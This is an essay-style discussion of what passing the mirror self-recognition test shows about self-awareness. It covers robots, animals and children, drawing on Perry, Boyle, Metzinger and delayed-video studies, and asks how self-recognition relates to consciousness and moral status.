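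A system that also represents others needs some way to mark itself. Anderson and Perlis imagine rescue robots that share everything they perceive. JP-B4 is in the path of a train and has to run, while another robot, KQ-C5, has to keep still to avoid a prowling tiger. If the robots pool these facts without recording which robot each one is about, JP-B4 may keep still in front of the train and KQ-C5 may run from the tiger. Unit 7 has the same problem with its ten models. A robot that models only its own body does not, because it has no other model to confuse with its own.

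Remote control is a harder case. Suppose unit 3's computer fails, and unit 7 drives it by radio for an hour. Unit 7's model of unit 3 now guides its commands as directly as its model of its own body does. Perry ties the self to special ways of finding out about oneself, such as lowering one's head to look for lint, as well as special ways of acting. But unit 7 could also receive unit 3's joint readings by radio. The main remaining difference is that unit 7's program would stop if a crate crushed unit 7, but could carry on if one crushed unit 3.

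Even this difference disappears for a language model that runs in a data centre and controls a body elsewhere. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) notes that "I" in such a system's output could refer to the model, the service, a character or the current session. When such an agent says "that is me" at a mirror, it may have correctly identified the body it controls, but it is unclear whether that body is the agent. The proposal therefore works best when the same machine senses, decides and moves.

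It also leaves out recognition. In the version with mirrors, Perry had an action-guiding representation of his body, which he was using to steer a cart, but he didn't connect it with the man in the mirror. Guiding action can make a representation first-personal, but recognizing a reflection as "me" requires something else.

### Thinking "that's me"

Boyle thinks that passing the mirror test reveals this connection. Many first-person thoughts don't require us to identify anyone. If you feel your arm moving, you can't sensibly wonder whose arm it is. Philosophers call such thoughts immune to error through misidentification. But if you notice an angry face in live video of a crowd and decide that it is yours, you could be wrong about whose face it is, because you first saw that someone looked angry and then identified yourself as that person.

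Boyle calls the ability to have thoughts of the first kind subjective self-awareness, and thinks most animals have it. An animal has to act on its own hunger without first working out who is hungry. Objective self-awareness is the ability to identify oneself with an object in the world. Boyle's example is Winnie-the-Pooh, who follows the tracks of a "woozle" around a thicket until he learns that they are his own. To learn this, he has to think, "I am the one who left these tracks," but he doesn't have to recognise anything that looks like him.

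In Boyle's view, this thought is difficult because it connects two things that seem very different. We usually think of ourselves without describing ourselves as any kind of thing, while a figure in a mirror is one object among many. A monkey may know what its body looks like and how to find food with a mirror, and still be unable to connect the figure in the mirror with itself. A pass therefore shows that an animal can think of itself as an object like others. Boyle suggests that this ability is a step towards planning and understanding other minds, but doesn't claim that a pass shows a full concept of oneself.

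Epstein's pigeons and Haikonen's box with the wiper are a problem for this view, since both can find a mark without any general ability to think of themselves as objects. Boyle accepts that a subject can touch a mark without recognising itself, and treats passing the test as one sign of self-recognition among others, such as making faces and inspecting the teeth. This is a good reply for chimpanzees, which use the mirror in many ways that nobody taught them, but it gives little reason to think a machine recognises itself if it can do only the task its builders prepared it for.

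The order of difficulty may also be reversed in a machine. Unit 7 started with a list of ten objects that included itself, so "that is me" only requires it to select an entry. But it needed an extra rule to get out of the way of a crate, which an ape does easily. A machine's sense of its own arm is immune to misidentification only if the machine is wired correctly. If a technician plugged unit 8's elbow sensor into unit 7, unit 7's reading "my elbow is bent" would be about unit 8's elbow.

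Christopher Peacocke takes a similar view of the mirror test in *The Mirror of the World* (2014). He says that perspectival self-consciousness involves connecting the way one knows oneself from the inside with a view of oneself from the outside, and he counts recognising one's reflection as an example. He treats awareness of one's own mental states as a further kind of self-consciousness, so his view allows an animal to recognise its body in a mirror without thinking about its mind.

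### Seeing oneself as others do

Some psychologists and philosophers think the view from outside is a social one. On Philippe Rochat's 2003 scale, children progress from noticing that the reflection moves as they do to identifying it as themselves. Later they recognise themselves in older pictures, and at around four or five they begin to consider how they appear to other people. On this scale, passing the mirror test shows that a child can identify itself now, but not that it has reached the later levels.

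In *The Uncanny Mirror* (2011), Rochat and the philosopher Dan Zahavi argue that a mirror can be unsettling because it shows us how we appear to others. *Aidification of the self* offers a developmental version of this idea. Infants show toys to their caregivers and hide them, and so learn that other people can see their hands. The face comes last because they can't see it directly. It becomes fully part of their body image when they realise that the face in the mirror is the one others see.

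This may describe how people experience mirrors well, but passing the test probably doesn't require that experience. The Nao robot found marks on its face with no information about how it looked to anyone, and cleaner fish passed within hours without any obvious need to think about an audience. Rochat and Zahavi could answer that these subjects only use the mirror to find a mark and don't have the experience that people do. In that case, passing can't show that a subject has it.

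Gallup goes further and connects passing the test with understanding what others think and feel. He calls knowledge of oneself "an inductive springboard" for knowledge of others. For example, someone who knows that they hesitate when they can't see can predict that a blindfolded person will hesitate too. But such a prediction requires knowledge of one's own mind, which, as Boyle objects, a mark test doesn't involve.

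Stephane Savanah tries to close the gap by arguing that an animal that uses a reflection treats it as a symbol for something else, and that using symbols requires concepts. Savanah adds that concepts are so interconnected that any animal with them will have a concept of itself as an agent. Boyle replies that treating a picture as standing for something is different from classifying it, and only classifying requires concepts. An animal's network of concepts may also be incomplete. It could connect "blade" with "cut" without including the concept of an agent with a mind.

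Such arguments start by treating mirror self-recognition as an inference by a subject that already has mature self-awareness. Most models do the same, but Schwenkler argues in *Mental vs. Embodied Models of Mirrored Self-Recognition* that they need not. Robots support his view, because we can read their programs, and the Nao's contains nothing about beliefs or feelings, the robot's own or anyone else's. Gallup could still be right that self-recognition and mind-reading develop together in apes, but passing the mirror test would then be evidence of mind-reading only in animals where that connection holds.

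### A self-model without a self

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger denies that selves exist. He argues in *Being No One* (2003) that the brain builds a model of the whole organism and cannot recognise it as a model, which produces the experience of being someone. He calls such a model transparent because we look through it like a clean window. On this theory, a pass can show at most that a subject has a self-model it can connect with an image. It doesn't show that the model is conscious, and Metzinger has used the four-legged robot built by Bongard and colleagues as an example of a self-model without consciousness.

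Transparency may seem too easy to achieve. Unit 7's program contains no statement that its model is only a model, but this hardly gives it the experience of being a robot. Metzinger can reply that transparency, as he defines it, applies only to representations that are already conscious. That answers the objection, but it means that transparency can't explain why a model is conscious. Metzinger relies on other conditions to explain that, such as the information being available to many parts of the system at once, and the mirror test doesn't directly measure any of them.

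### The child on the recording

A mirror shows a subject only as it is now. In 1996, Daniel Povinelli, Keli Landau and Helen Perilloux tested whether young children could learn about themselves from a recording made a few minutes earlier. They filmed two- to four-year-olds playing a game while an experimenter secretly put a large sticker on each child's head. About three minutes later, they showed the child the video. Older children tended to reach up for the sticker, while younger ones generally did not. Many of the younger children could still say that the child on the screen was "me", or give their own name.

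*A longitudinal study of the emerging self* describes a later version of this procedure. The child searched for a cracker under three containers. In the first two rounds, an experimenter touched the child's forehead while praising them, to get them used to it. In the third, the experimenter put a sticker there, yellow for dark-haired children and blue for blond ones.

According to *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image*, children usually recognise themselves in delayed video about two years later than in a mirror. Povinelli attributes this gap to the recording requiring a sense of oneself that extends through time, whereas a mirror requires only a sense of oneself here and now. To reach for the sticker seen in the recording, the child has to think that the figure was them at an earlier time, that they are still the same person, and that the sticker is probably still there.

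Perry makes a related point about how we collect information. In Tokyo on Tuesday he can truly think "Japanese is the official language here", and in Palo Alto on Friday, "Senator Stanford used to live near here", but it doesn't follow that both are true of one place. But what he learned about himself on Tuesday is still about him on Friday, because his "I" always refers to the same person. A child who says "me" at the screen without checking for the sticker may not yet be using the word to connect past and present in this way.

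The delay may have other explanations. The chimpanzee paper notes that no evidence has confirmed the theory, and that abilities unrelated to self-recognition may be responsible. Children also seem to recognise themselves later in live video than in mirrors, so the screen may be part of the problem. A child could also know who was on the recording but assume the sticker had since fallen off.

*Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus) recognize their own past actions* reports that three-year-olds who recognise themselves in a mirror fail to recognise their own actions on video when it is delayed by only two seconds. The delay may break the match between the movement they feel and the movement they see. This seems more plausible than the explanation that they have no sense of having existed two seconds ago.

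*Investigating self-recognition in bonobos* describes a test of five young chimpanzees, three of which recognised themselves in mirrors. Those three were also better at removing stickers from their heads when they watched live video or video delayed by one to four seconds. They might have a sense of their own past, but they might also have learned the delay, as Stoytchev's robot did. A delay of several minutes is a better test because nobody can match movements over a gap that long.

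To pass the children's version, Unit 7 would need only a rule that stickers stay on until something removes them, because its cameras record the time and the robot's number. It could then look at the recording and clean its own head. This would show that it can apply old information about its body to the present, but not that it remembers the event or cares about its future.

### Experience and moral status

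Self-recognition and conscious experience seem able to occur separately, although researchers have widely used the mirror test to distinguish conscious from non-conscious species, according to the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2017). We can describe everything Haikonen's box does at a mirror, from blinking its lamp to moving its wiper, without supposing that it feels anything. Anderson and Perlis chose robots for their examples partly to keep the two separate. They wanted to explain how a system could apply a fact to itself, whether or not it is conscious.

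A ten-month-old baby usually fails the mark test but can presumably feel pain. People with mirrored-self misidentification no longer recognise their reflection, but they still have feelings. If moral status depends on being able to suffer, neither passing nor failing the test settles whether a being has it. A sense of oneself extended through time might also matter, because a being with hopes for its future has more to lose, but an ordinary mirror test provides no evidence of that sense either.

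Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, derive a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. Two of them, agency and embodiment, are relevant to robots that take mirror tests, although passing such a test is not itself on the list. Agency means learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals, especially by responding flexibly when goals compete. Embodiment means modelling how one's outputs affect one's inputs and using that model in perception or control.

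TIAGo fits the embodiment indicator fairly well, because it learned where its hand would appear after a movement and used this to decide whether an image was its own. The version of Gemini that described the wheeled robot does not, because it controlled nothing. How a machine recognises itself therefore matters more for this indicator than whether it passes. Butlin, Long and colleagues treat the indicators as evidence that can add up, and don't regard any one as proof. Khadangi warns that we must establish that the indicators belong to a single entity before adding them up, which is a concern when one program moves the body and another describes it.

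People may draw conclusions much more quickly. CCM, a consumer-marketing centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, summarises an experiment by Magnus Söderlund in which some participants encountered a household robot that was good at recognising itself and others encountered one that was not. Participants rated the service of the robot that was good at it more highly, and the analysis indicated that this was because they thought it was better able to learn and to understand what others think. They were making something like Gallup's inference, although the experimenter had decided in advance how well the robot would recognise itself.
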